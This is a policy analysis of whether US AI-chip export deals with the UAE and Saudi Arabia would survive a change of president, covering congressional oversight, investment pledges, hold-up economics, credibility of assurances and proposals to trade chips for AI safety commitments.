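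The Treasury Department did something similar that summer. On 21 June it issued a two-month licence for trade in Iranian oil, then revoked it on 7 July after new Iranian attacks on shipping, giving traders nine days to wind up their business. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff thought companies might reasonably trust such licences less in future. The text of the UAE's exemption has no comparable trigger, but BIS granted it partly as a reward for help in the same war, and gratitude may fade after the war.

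An agreement that Congress has approved holds up better, even against the president who negotiated it. Trump's first administration negotiated the USMCA, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. His second administration declined to extend it at its first scheduled review in July 2026. The agreement still runs until 2036, with annual reviews, unless one of the countries leaves on six months' notice. Trump can use the reviews to ask for better terms, but companies know which rules apply in the meantime.

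### The 2026 elections and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to AP's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). With two Senate races still open, *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) gives them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents.

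Democratic control of Congress is enough to pass a resolution against the Gulf chip deals, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take the votes of about 32 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate. As the election results came in, Trump said on television, "I have the ultimate power. It's called veto" (Gornall, 2026, *Will Democratic control of Congress change Trump's Middle East policy?*).

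The administration may also ignore what Congress passes, as it did in 2026 after both chambers, with a handful of Republican votes, passed a resolution to end the Iran war. Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Five ways US foreign policy may change with a Democratic Congress*, expected Democrats to use hearings, spending and nominations to press Trump on the war. The same tools would work on chips.

**Hearings and subpoenas.** Investigations into chip exports have already begun under the Republicans because of the Nvidia scandal. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, threatened Jensen Huang with a subpoena in November, and that the Foreign Affairs chair asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify. These inquiries are about China, but from January Democrats can turn them towards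 the Gulf. Gregory Meeks could only ask for the text of the UAE deal in August 2026, but he is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee and could then subpoena it.

The administration could resist subpoenas for a long time. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Private companies find it harder to refuse, so the first new documents may come from them. Meeks, Jamie Raskin and Sydney Kamlager-Dove have already written to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's son Brandon, who chairs the family's finance firm, Cantor Fitzgerald. They want to know whether the firm's business interests influenced export decisions, according to International Business Times' *House Democrats Investigate Whether Lutnick's Business Ties Influenced a Decision* (2026).

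Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular task. It could use this power against G42, whose exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If a spending bill barred BIS from paying for that notice, the exemption would lapse. Trump would have to sign the bill, but he might not think G42 worth a veto that could shut down parts of the government. The new Congress has only about three months before the deadline, so unless a spending bill comes up in that time, the ban could block only a later renewal.

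The Senate has to confirm any new Commerce Secretary or head of BIS. If Lutnick or Kessler left, Democrats could refuse to hold a vote on a successor until the administration handed over the UAE's security commitments. But Trump would still choose the nominee, and he could leave an acting official in charge for months.

None of this is likely to stop the chip shipments before January 2029. It may matter more to the next president, who would inherit sworn testimony and published documents. If the documents show clean audits and careful licensing, they would help G42. If they don't, they would give a new Commerce Secretary the findings needed to act in the first month.

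### What possible 2028 candidates have said

Trump cannot run again, and the two Republicans the press mentions most often as possible successors are both associated with his Gulf policy. Marco Rubio signed the AI partnership with Saudi Arabia as Secretary of State. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice for AI, and officials later made the same argument for the Gulf deals. Other Republicans might be tougher. Josh Hawley pressed Lutnick to strengthen export controls before Lutnick took office.

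Among Democrats, Chris Murphy has made the strongest criticism, arguing in the 2025 debate on the helicopters that the UAE had paid the Trump family for its chips. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, wrote to World Liberty Financial in February 2026 to ask about the Emirati stake in the company. Governors who might run for president, such as Gavin Newsom, have never had to vote on chip exports, and Nvidia is based in Newsom's state.

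Candidates' statements are a weak guide to what they do in office. In October 2020 Biden promised to reassess relations with Saudi Arabia and make sure that America did not "check its values at the door" to sell arms. He suspended sales of offensive weapons in early 2021, but in 2022, with oil prices high, he flew to Jeddah to meet the crown prince, and in 2024 he lifted the suspension. Rubio demanded strict nuclear terms for Saudi Arabia as a senator but recommended looser ones as Secretary of State.

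The next president will probably inherit a Saudi jet sale as well. In September 2026 the administration approved the $24 billion sale of F-35s that Trump had first announced just before the crown prince's visit in November 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Irish Times' *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) noted that American intelligence officers were worried about Chinese espionage and that the sale was likely to meet opposition in Congress. How Democrats treat the sale in 2027 should give Riyadh an early idea of how they will treat Humain.

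### Which outcome is likeliest

A Republican president from Trump's circle would probably keep the chip deals but might ask for better terms, perhaps more Emirati money. Trump's officials have also asked for better terms in their own North American trade agreement.

A Democratic president would most likely start as Biden did in 2021, with a review in the first weeks and a pause on pending licences. A review is easy to justify because every administration holds them. It would probably leave the deals in place but impose stricter conditions on G42 and Humain, such as a cap on chips or more intrusive audits. American cloud companies would get through the review more easily. Delays and renegotiation can still end a deal that nobody formally cancels, as happened with the F-35 sale.

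Letting a permission lapse would be even easier. If BIS keeps renewing G42's exemption for less than a year at a time, as it did in July 2026, the exemption will expire during the new president's first year unless the new Commerce Secretary renews it. The American companies' exemptions have no end date, so the secretary would have to act to remove them.

Open cancellation is less likely, but the odds depend heavily on the campaign. Trump had promised voters that he would leave the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement, so staying would have done him some political harm. If the Democratic nominee spends 2028 saying the UAE got its chips through bribery, renewing G42's exemption a few months later would be awkward. A nominee who talks mainly about China could more easily accept an audited G42.

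A delay would hurt a chip buyer more than it hurt the Emirati air force. The F-35 sale spent almost eleven months under Biden before the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, but the UAE still had its F-16s and had French Rafales on order. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so a similar delay in 2029 would leave G42 roughly a generation behind its American competitors, and the only obvious alternative supplier would be Huawei.

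## Whether investment pledges hold the deals in place

If a Commerce Secretary stopped chip sales to G42 in 2029, the United States could lose much of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest there by 2035. A president might hesitate to take that risk. How much the pledge protects the deal depends on how much of the money is new and whether the UAE would withdraw it if chip sales stopped.

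### The size of the pledges

The Emirati pledge amounts to $140 billion a year, more than a quarter of the country's annual output. AGBI (2025), a Gulf business news site, reported that Neil Quilliam of the think tank Chatham House called that "not viable" when the White House announced the plan. MEES, an energy newsletter, wrote that sums on this scale were unlikely ever to arrive, but it still expected both Gulf states to invest heavily.

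The UAE has the money to meet its pledge, since its sovereign wealth funds hold about $2.7 trillion, according to Gulf House. But it has never invested abroad at close to the pace the pledge requires. The Belfer Center's *Capital as Statecraft* (2025) counted $449 billion of Emirati investment across 138 countries between 2015 and 2025. The UAE would have to invest at about three times that yearly rate in the United States alone.

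Saudi Arabia's promise looks even harder to keep. It first offered $600 billion over four years. That is $150 billion a year, slightly more than the Belfer Center's figure for Saudi investment over the whole decade, $147.5 billion. The crown prince has since raised the offer to almost $1 trillion, or nearly $250 billion a year if the four years still apply.

It is also unclear what spending counts toward the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. The White House's original statement, as Semafor quoted it in March 2025, described a plan to "substantially increase" existing investments. A year later Semafor described the $1.4 trillion as a framework for investment and procurement. If procurement counts, the UAE could include the Nvidia chips it buys for Abu Dhabi in the spending it promised in exchange for permission to buy them.

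### What the UAE has invested so far

BIS justified its July 2026 rule partly by citing Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion" (Federal Register). That can't be right in the usual sense, which is ownership of a substantial share of a business, because Japan is the largest direct investor and had $827 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). The White House's own figure for the UAE was $35 billion in 2023, in a fact sheet reprinted by the American Presidency Project.

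The trillion-dollar figure presumably includes shares, bonds and property, but it is still hard to reproduce. Voronoi's *Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, and UAE Hold $1.11 Trillion in U.S. Financial Markets* (2025) puts Emirati holdings of American shares and bonds at $282 billion, though such counts can miss money that passes through banks in other countries.

The best outside total for the pledge's first year comes from a business lobby, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. Its *Delivering on Promises* counted more than $100 billion of deals announced since Trump's May 2025 visit. That is less than a tenth of the $1.4 trillion pledge, and it includes trade as well as investment. Emirati officials still say they are ahead of their first-year targets. Ambassador Al Otaiba repeated this in October 2026 and put the total in the hundreds of billions, but he did not disclose the targets or show how the projects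 he listed added up to that sum, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026).

Official statistics suggest that little of the pledged money has yet become direct investment. German companies added the most to their American holdings in 2025, at $49 billion, followed by Canadian companies with $39 billion. The UAE therefore added less than $39 billion, unless a lot of its money went through other countries.

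Some of the money the UAE pledged was coming anyway. An aluminium smelter was the only completely new project it disclosed when it made the pledge, and many of the others extended earlier deals (Trade Treasury Payments' *UAE commits $1.4 trillion to US economy*). The smelter, in Oklahoma, was still at the planning stage in June 2026 (Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors*, 2026). MGX had joined a data-centre fund with BlackRock and Microsoft in 2024 and backed the American Stargate project in January 2025, two months before the pledge.

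Energy accounts for more than a quarter of the $1.4 trillion. The National (2026) reported that the UAE aims to raise its American energy investments from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035. The overseas arm of Abu Dhabi's state oil company is responsible for much of the work. An oil company looking for gas projects would have had good reason to invest in the United States even without a chip deal.

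### Matching data centres

The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones is more specific than the $1.4 trillion, but there are at least three versions of it:

- **Capacity.** The White House's version goes by the size and power of the data centres.
- **Chips.** Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar, in a story carried as The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).
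- **Construction.** In Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*, the UAE owes a dollar of American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on data centres in its own region.

The cost of the UAE's matching commitment could vary by billions of dollars depending on what it has to match. Suppose G42 buys 100,000 chips, its reported share for one year, for $5 billion, and spends another $7 billion on the buildings and power supply. Matching the chips alone would cost the UAE $5 billion, while matching the whole project would cost $12 billion. If the UAE had to match computing capacity instead, it would need about 300MW in the United States, whatever that cost.

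The capacity version might also be the cheapest, because the White House wording, as quoted by KSL, lets the UAE "finance" a data centre instead of building one. If MGX lent a tenth of the cost of a 300MW site in Texas, it is unclear from that wording whether the UAE could count all 300MW or only 30MW. It is also unclear whether older projects count, such as the AI supercomputers that G42 built in California and Texas with the American chipmaker Cerebras before the deal.

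The two governments could resolve all of this by publishing a list of the American data centres that qualify. They do not seem to have done so, although the Abu Dhabi campus is about to open. Until they do, a new administration could claim that the UAE had fallen short of its pledge, and the UAE would struggle to disprove it.

### Licences in exchange for investment

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would not approve Nvidia's licences to export chips to the UAE until the country had finalised its investments, which frustrated Jensen Huang and several administration officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The UAE had concrete investment plans by October, when the first licences were approved, and Bloomberg's sources said later licences would depend partly on how those plans developed.

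The connection has been looser since then. The Commerce Department attached only security and reporting conditions to the November 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain. In June 2026 Lutnick reviewed a progress report on Emirati investment with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, according to UAE Preferred. BIS eased its rules for the UAE five weeks later but did not make the exemptions depend on investment.

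The exchange of money for licences therefore seems to have depended on Lutnick. A successor would have no investment condition to enforce, and the UAE could not cite a rule entitling it to chips in return for its spending. The delay in 2025 might even count against the deal in a later review, because it is hard to explain why the chips had to wait for an investment plan if they were safe to send, and the plan didn't make them safer if they weren't.

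### Tariff pledges after the Supreme Court ruling

Other governments promised investment in return for lower tariffs. In 2025 Japan pledged $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion. Trump had imposed many of his tariffs under an emergency powers law, but the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the law did not allow them. Both governments could then have tried to drop their pledges.

Japan and South Korea did not drop their investment pledges after the ruling against some of Trump's tariffs, at least in the following weeks. Japan had announced its first projects only days before the ruling and said it would carry on. South Korea's parliament passed a law in March to set up its investment scheme. Trump could still hurt both countries, since the ruling left his tariffs on cars in place and he was already preparing to replace the ones he had lost. Both also rely on American troops for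 their defence.

Tariffs mattered much less to the UAE, which wanted chips and protection. It made its pledge in March 2025, before the emergency tariffs of April, and sold only $7.6 billion of goods to the United States that year. Courts are unlikely to take away Washington's power to restrict chip exports, so a president in 2029 will have more leverage over Emirati investment than Trump has over Japan's. The UAE therefore has a reason to keep investing, but this leverage does not give a president a reason to keep licensing chip exports.

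The Oklahoma smelter is an exception, because the United States taxes imported aluminium under a separate law that the ruling did not affect. That tariff gives the smelter's Emirati owner a reason to build in America even if G42 receives no more chips.

### Whether Americans would defend the deals

Investment can protect the chip deals only if it benefits Americans who would then lobby for G42's chips, and only if the next president listens to them.

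Some Americans benefit from Emirati investment. The White House credited Emirati direct investment with supporting more than 33,000 jobs in 2023. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, has backed the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which has factories in New York and Vermont, for over 15 years. But GlobalFoundries' workers don't need G42 to have Nvidia chips, so they would have a reason to lobby for the chip deal only if they thought Abu Dhabi would sell its stake in retaliation, and selling a good investment for that reason would hurt the fund itself. Most Emirati money is less visible. About 72 percent of the overseas investment by UAE sovereign funds is in portfolio holdings such as shares and bonds, according to AGBI, and few people know or care that Abu Dhabi owns them.

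Emirati investment can also provoke political opposition in the United States. In 2006 the Dubai company DP World bought a British firm that ran terminals at several American ports. President George W. Bush threatened to veto any bill to block the purchase, but a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it, and DP World gave up the American terminals.

Legislators whose districts benefit from a policy may not defend it when their party turns against it. Biden's 2022 climate law brought factories mostly to Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to scrap its energy tax credits. Nearly all of those still in the House voted in July 2025 for a law that ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. The credit for making batteries and other parts largely survived, so the lobbying may have had some effect.

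A president may care little about jobs in states that vote for the other party. In August 2025 Trump's administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm for Rhode Island and Connecticut, which both vote Democratic. The project was about 80 percent complete and half owned by the Danish company Ørsted. A court let work resume a month later. Oklahoma is safely Republican, so a Democratic president would have little to lose by upsetting the backers of an Emirati smelter there.

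American companies with business in the Gulf would defend the deals more strongly. Microsoft alone plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, as Fortune reported. But this is American money going to the UAE, and Microsoft would mainly defend its own access to chips. When BIS required licences for chips going to five more countries in November 2026, it exempted qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reported the sales (Morrison Foerster). A new Commerce Secretary could use a similar exemption to cut off G42 without inconveniencing Microsoft.

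OpenAI might be G42's best advocate. MGX has invested in OpenAI, which is also the main tenant of the campus that G42 is building. OpenAI would lose computing power and an investor's goodwill if G42 could no longer fill the buildings with chips.

### The hold-up problem

A company that builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi cannot move it when the terms change. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*: once one side has made an investment it can't recover, the other side can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon described it in 1971 for mining and oil companies. Host governments often gave them generous terms, then raised their taxes once they had dug the mine or drilled the wells. In the Gulf the host is the vulnerable side, because the United States controls the supply of chips.

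Suppose a partner spends 100 on a data centre that earns 20 a year for seven years, a profit of 40. If Washington cuts off new chips and support after three years and the data centre has to close, the partner gets back only 60 and loses 40. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the partner breaks even, without discounting, when the chance of a cut-off is 50 percent, and it shouldn't build if the chance is higher.

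The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Highest chance of a cut-off at which it still breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 50 percent |
| The data centre earns 25 a year | 75 percent |
| The cut-off comes after two years | 40 percent |
| The partner can sell the buildings and power supply for 20 after a cut-off | 67 percent |
| The old chips go on earning 10 a year until year seven | 100 percent |
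| Future earnings are discounted at 5 percent a year | 26 percent |
| Future earnings are discounted at 8 percent a year | 8 percent |

Discounting matters most here because the profit comes in the last two years, whose returns are worth the least today. At a 10 percent discount rate, the partner would lose money even if chip deliveries never stopped. A state fund that accepts low returns can therefore build under conditions that would deter a private company.

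Washington can also hurt the partner without cutting off the chips. After three years, the partner has recovered 60 of the 100 it invested and can earn another 80 if supply continues, so it would pay almost anything under 80 to keep going. If a new administration demands 40, the partner will agree and make no profit overall. If the demand is 60, it will still agree and lose 20 overall. It would have refused either demand before building.

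Some demands on the UAE already look like this. Fourteen months after the deal, with construction under way, BIS gave G42 until April 2027 to become an American company. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a New Lines Institute report by Hussain (2026), recommends that Washington make each year's chip imports conditional on more regulatory cooperation. That would be a sensible way to enforce security promises, but it would also let every new administration renegotiate the terms.

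Exchanging investment for chips in small steps would help both sides, because neither would have much at stake in any one round. The UAE could commit a few billion dollars whenever a few billion dollars' worth of chips arrives, and Bloomberg's version of the matching rule works roughly this way. But data centres are hard to fund in small steps, because G42 has to build the power supply and cooling for a whole site years before it buys the last chips for it.

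The UAE's own leverage comes from money it has pledged but not yet invested. If it invested $140 billion a year, it would still have about $860 billion left to invest when Trump leaves office. A new president would be reluctant to lose that money if they expected it to arrive, but they might conclude from the UAE's first-year figures that most of it never would.

### Chips already delivered

The United States cannot undo the sale of the chips in Abu Dhabi. Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that approving data centres in the Gulf would be an error "difficult to reverse", as quoted in Combs's *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks. An inspection would show whether the chips were still there, but it would not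 help a president get them back.

Installed chips lose value gradually. Large cloud companies typically write off servers over about five or six years. The chips also need spare parts and software updates, which BIS could restrict. If 5 percent failed each year and G42 could not replace them, about three quarters would still work after five years, but they would be several generations old.

Still, ageing chips can serve existing models to customers for years, so in the table row where old chips keep earning, the partner gets its 100 back even if a cut-off is certain. The UAE therefore does best by getting chips early and paying late. Lutnick wanted the opposite in 2025, when he held back the licences until he had seen the investment plans.

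### What each side would lose

| How the deal ends | What the United States would lose | What the UAE would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only G42 loses its chips | G42's orders, some future Emirati investment, and probably its view of who uses G42's chips | New chips for its leading AI company, and much of the return on buildings designed for them |
| All chip exports to the UAE stop | The same, plus much of what American companies have invested there | The same, plus the American operators of its campus |

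In AI, the UAE would lose far more. As long as Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can sell G42's share to someone else, but G42 would struggle to replace Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that in 2025 Huawei offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older-model chips, along with remote access to better ones in China, and found little interest.

The American losses would be small for the whole economy but would fall heavily on a few companies. Foreign direct investment in the United States totaled $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025, and the UAE's share was well under 1 percent, based on the White House's figure. AI companies are more exposed because few investors can provide as much money as the industry needs. MGX alone planned to put about $7 billion into the American Stargate project, according to Hussain, and the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University expects the future of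 high tech to depend on Gulf money.

A president would also have to consider interests unrelated to chips, especially the UAE's help against Iran. These might protect the relationship better than the investment does, but they would not necessarily protect G42, because a president could keep the defence partnership and offer the UAE more chips through American companies instead.

Saudi Arabia has less to lose for now, since most of Humain's chips have yet to arrive. But it also has less leverage, because its first $600 billion was due within four years and a president in 2029 will already know how much of that was invested.

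## Whether a treaty could rest on deals that can be revoked

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have promised money and security in return for chips, but the published terms put no limits on the AI systems they may build. Some writers on AI governance want states to accept such limits, for example by testing the most powerful models before anyone uses them, and would offer computing power partly in return. A treaty of this kind, in the broad international sense, might build on the Gulf deals, since both governments have already accepted conditions in exchange for chips.

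### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could object in three steps:

1. A state accepts limits under a treaty only if it expects the promised benefit to continue.
2. A permission that one administration can withdraw at will cannot support that expectation.
3. A treaty therefore cannot rest on permissions of this kind.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, which depends partly on what makes one government believe another's assurance. Political scientists have studied that question mainly in connection with threats.

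### How assurance works

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that a threat works only if a promise comes with it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes his example that "One more step and I shoot" is useless unless the other person also believes "And if you stop I won't". Schelling thought this promise was harder to demonstrate when the target has to do something, such as move back a mile, than when it only has to stay put. A long record of keeping one's word helps make the promise believable.

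A threat can fail when its targets have no assurance that complying will help. In May 2017, hackers used ransomware to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded up to $600 for each. A week later only about 300 victims had paid, as Reid Pauly notes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Many victims correctly doubted that paying would bring their files back.

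Once a data centre in Abu Dhabi depends on American chips, an offer to keep selling them if the UAE follows the rules is also a threat to stop if it doesn't. The UAE then needs to know that following the rules will be enough to keep the sales going.

Cebul and colleagues tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents who read that China had kept its word were about 13 percent less willing to resist the new demand. They took China's threat just as seriously but were more confident that China would demand nothing further. When China had the stronger forces, respondents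 found its threat more believable but were less inclined to believe its promise of restraint.

The 13 percent figure comes from members of the public judging one invented crisis, so it is weak evidence of how Emirati officials would respond. The effect of power probably does apply to them, though. The United States controls the supply of the best chips, so it could clearly cut the UAE off, but that same power may make the UAE doubt that Washington will stop at its current demands.

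Pauly, in *When Do Threats Work?*, the opening chapter of the same book, calls this problem the *assurance dilemma*: what a government does to make its threat more believable can make its promise not to punish less believable. He used archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to study attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from getting nuclear weapons. He found three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does:

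- The same punishment may serve several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.
- Someone else may do the punishing. Ronald Reagan's officials tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid until Congress passed its own sanctions.
- Complying may reveal new offences. In the 1990s, Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, and stopped cooperating once Saddam concluded that nothing would lift the sanctions.

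The UAE could face all three problems. Washington uses the same chip permissions to press it on China, investment and G42's nationality, and critics in Congress would add the World Liberty payments, so giving way on one demand would not secure the chips. Congress or the Treasury could also overrule a friendly Commerce Secretary. And if G42's tracking system worked well, it would show American officials every mistake, so G42 might be safer with a less effective one.

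Pauly's remedies suggest that Washington could tie each demand to a separate permission, so that a quarrel over investment would not affect chips, and promise not to punish small breaches that G42 reports itself. The UAE is in a better position than Pauly's four countries, though, because it is a partner and faces no threat of invasion. Pauly also accepts that trust may ease the problem.

### Signals that a later president would inherit

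Leaders can also make a commitment believable by making it costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

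Neither method works well across a change of president. Trump might suffer if he broke a commitment that his State Department had called "ironclad", but a successor who had campaigned against the deal would probably gain by breaking it. Most of the money sunk in Abu Dhabi comes from the Emiratis or American companies, so it doesn't show how committed the US government is. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the same distinction to international bodies, which can either bind a government or signal that it is serious. A weak treaty on chips might only signal seriousness, and the UAE would learn mostly about the president who signed it.

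Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more kinds of cost: instalments, which a government keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, all four kinds made a commitment more believable when the costs were high, but reducible costs also worked when they were low.

Washington could use a reducible cost, which it would pay up front and recover by keeping the deal. For example, it might pay $1 billion into an account run by a neutral bank and get $100 million back for each year it issued the chip licences. A president who stopped the licences after four years would forfeit the remaining $600 million to the UAE. Congress would have to provide the money, and a determined president might well think the loss worth it.

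### Does the benefit have to last?

States often accept limits for reasons other than a promised reward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful nuclear technology, but suppliers have always decided for themselves what to export, and they tightened their rules after India's nuclear test in 1974. Nearly all members have stayed, largely because the treaty also keeps their neighbours from building bombs. An AI treaty might last for a similar reason if governments came to fear each other's AI systems enough. In the Gulf deals, though, the partner states have mainly wanted chips, so chips would have to be their main reason for accepting limits.

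The benefit does not have to be certain, either. Pauly found that governments will risk relying on assurances they only partly believe. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 while suspecting that the Americans and British would attack him anyway. Their aircraft helped to overthrow him in 2011, but Iran still signed a nuclear deal in 2015.

Whether a state can take back what it gave up matters more than whether the deal can be revoked. If the UAE let foreign inspectors into its data centres, it could turn them away as soon as chip shipments stopped. Iran similarly began enriching uranium beyond the nuclear deal's limits after Trump withdrew the US from the deal. Other concessions are harder to reverse. If the UAE replaced its Huawei networks or abandoned a plan to make its own chips, it would need years to undo the decision.

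Suppose removing Chinese equipment costs the UAE 50 once, inspections cost 5 a year, and American chips bring in 20 a year. Inspections alone pay off in every year the chips arrive. Removing the equipment as well pays off only after about three years and four months. A deal signed in a president's first months could reach that point before the next inauguration, but one signed in the third year could not. The first premise therefore holds for expensive, permanent concessions but not for many others.

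### Can a revocable permission support the expectation?

From 1980, Chinese goods paid normal US tariffs only because of a waiver that the president had to renew every year. The House voted to end this treatment three times in the early 1990s. Ending it would have raised the average tariff from about 4 percent to 37 percent. Presidents of both parties kept renewing the waiver, companies built supply chains around it, and American trade with China grew for two decades.

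Congress voted in 2000 to make China's normal tariff treatment permanent once it joined the World Trade Organization. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that US imports from China afterward grew most for the goods whose tariffs would have risen most if the treatment had been revoked. So the revocable treatment had supported a great deal of trade, but the risk of losing it had held some back.

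The second premise is too strong because a president who can withdraw a permission may be unlikely to do so, and repeated renewal can convince a partner of this. But the UAE doesn't have the record of renewals that China had by 2000. No president has yet inherited the 2025 deal, and leading members of the opposition party have condemned it.

The UAE might also treat chip exports as Trump's policy rather than America's. Cebul and colleagues distinguish a leader's reputation, such as Trump's for unpredictability, from a country's, such as America's for refusing to bargain with hostage-takers. If Emirati officials credit Trump personally for the chips, they will learn little about his successor from two more years of deliveries. Pauly suspects that democracies find it harder to give assurances because power swings between parties, though he did not test this.

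### Two deals with different exit rules

Defenders of the current deals could reply that revocability is useful, because a partner that can lose its chips at any moment has a reason to keep to the terms. Two hypothetical deals show when this is true.

Both supply a partner with chips worth 100 a year to it, and both require the same audits. Under the *at-will* deal, Washington can stop supply for any reason on any day. Under the *for-cause* deal, it can stop only for listed breaches, such as letting a Chinese military institute use the chips, and only after 90 days' notice. The partner may be tempted to cheat if a Chinese customer offers enough money. It compares its chances of keeping the chips for another year if it complies and if it cheats:

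| Deal | If it complies | If it cheats | Offer needed to tempt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-will, and a new president may cut it off anyway | 80 percent | 10 percent | More than 70 |
| At-will, but presidents rarely use the power | 98 percent | 10 percent | More than 88 |
| For-cause, with good audits | 98 percent | 20 percent | More than 78 |
| For-cause, with weak audits | 98 percent | 50 percent | More than 48 |

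I have chosen these figures only to illustrate the point.

 

Washington's leverage comes from the gap between the first two columns. An at-will deal gives the most leverage if presidents show restraint, but less than a well-audited for-cause deal if they don't. Revocability therefore gives Washington more leverage when the partner already trusts it as a supplier. When trust is low, Washington can get better behavior from the partner by giving up some of its freedom to punish, as long as auditors can prove a breach.

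The table leaves out one drawback of the for-cause deal, which is that its list of breaches might omit a danger nobody foresaw, such as the partner changing sides in a war. A clause letting both governments add breaches by agreement would help only if the partner consented. But a partner with a for-cause deal could justify building data centres that take ten years to pay off, and could accept the more permanent concessions that an AI treaty might require.

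### Security rules that a treaty could adopt

A treaty could use parts of the Gulf deals even if their chip permissions are unreliable. The UAE Embassy says G42's pilot system uses cryptography to track every workload on its chips, and Hussain says the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods. Hussain proposes making location trackers a formal part of the US-UAE rules, having the UAE report on its chips shipment by shipment, and judging its performance by how often and when chips are diverted. A deal that can be revoked only for cause could use that measure to define a breach.

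These tools check where the chips are and who uses them. Enforcing a treaty that limited AI development would also require knowing what the chips were doing, for example whether a customer was training a model above some agreed size. G42's workload records might help with that if the treaty made the voluntary system compulsory.

### Proposals to exchange chips for safety commitments

In the best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies would lead an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to common safety standards, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep dangerous capabilities from states outside the agreement. An international body would write the standards, each member would put them into its own law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that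 broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models.

O'Keefe does not discuss what would happen if a new US administration lost interest. He comes closest when he suggests that members might want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A 2024 Lawfare podcast with O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier covered a related worry, whether the plan was feasible while Congress was stagnating.

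He worries more about the opposite kind of broken promise, in which a poorer member might collect chips or model weights and then leave. He therefore wants benefits that a state cannot take with it, such as subsidised access to models and reserved computing capacity. These protect suppliers but leave recipients more exposed. A country that rented all its computing power from American data centres would lose it if Washington pulled out, whereas the UAE would keep the chips it has installed. No form of benefit fully protects both sides, so negotiators would have to decide which side bears more of the risk.

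O'Keefe compares the early stage of his plan to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War. CoCom lasted from 1950 to 1994 without a treaty, so informal export arrangements can survive many changes of government. But its members were united by fear of the Soviet Union, and they agreed on what to withhold from an enemy, which is different from agreeing to keep supplying a partner.

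Proposals for the Gulf are more modest. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia while making sure that neither overtakes America in computing power. That limit would protect American primacy more than AI safety, so it is a poor starting point for a treaty that many countries would want to join.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on AI supply chains, began on 12 December 2025 with the United States and six partners. Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026), and the EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August it had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026).

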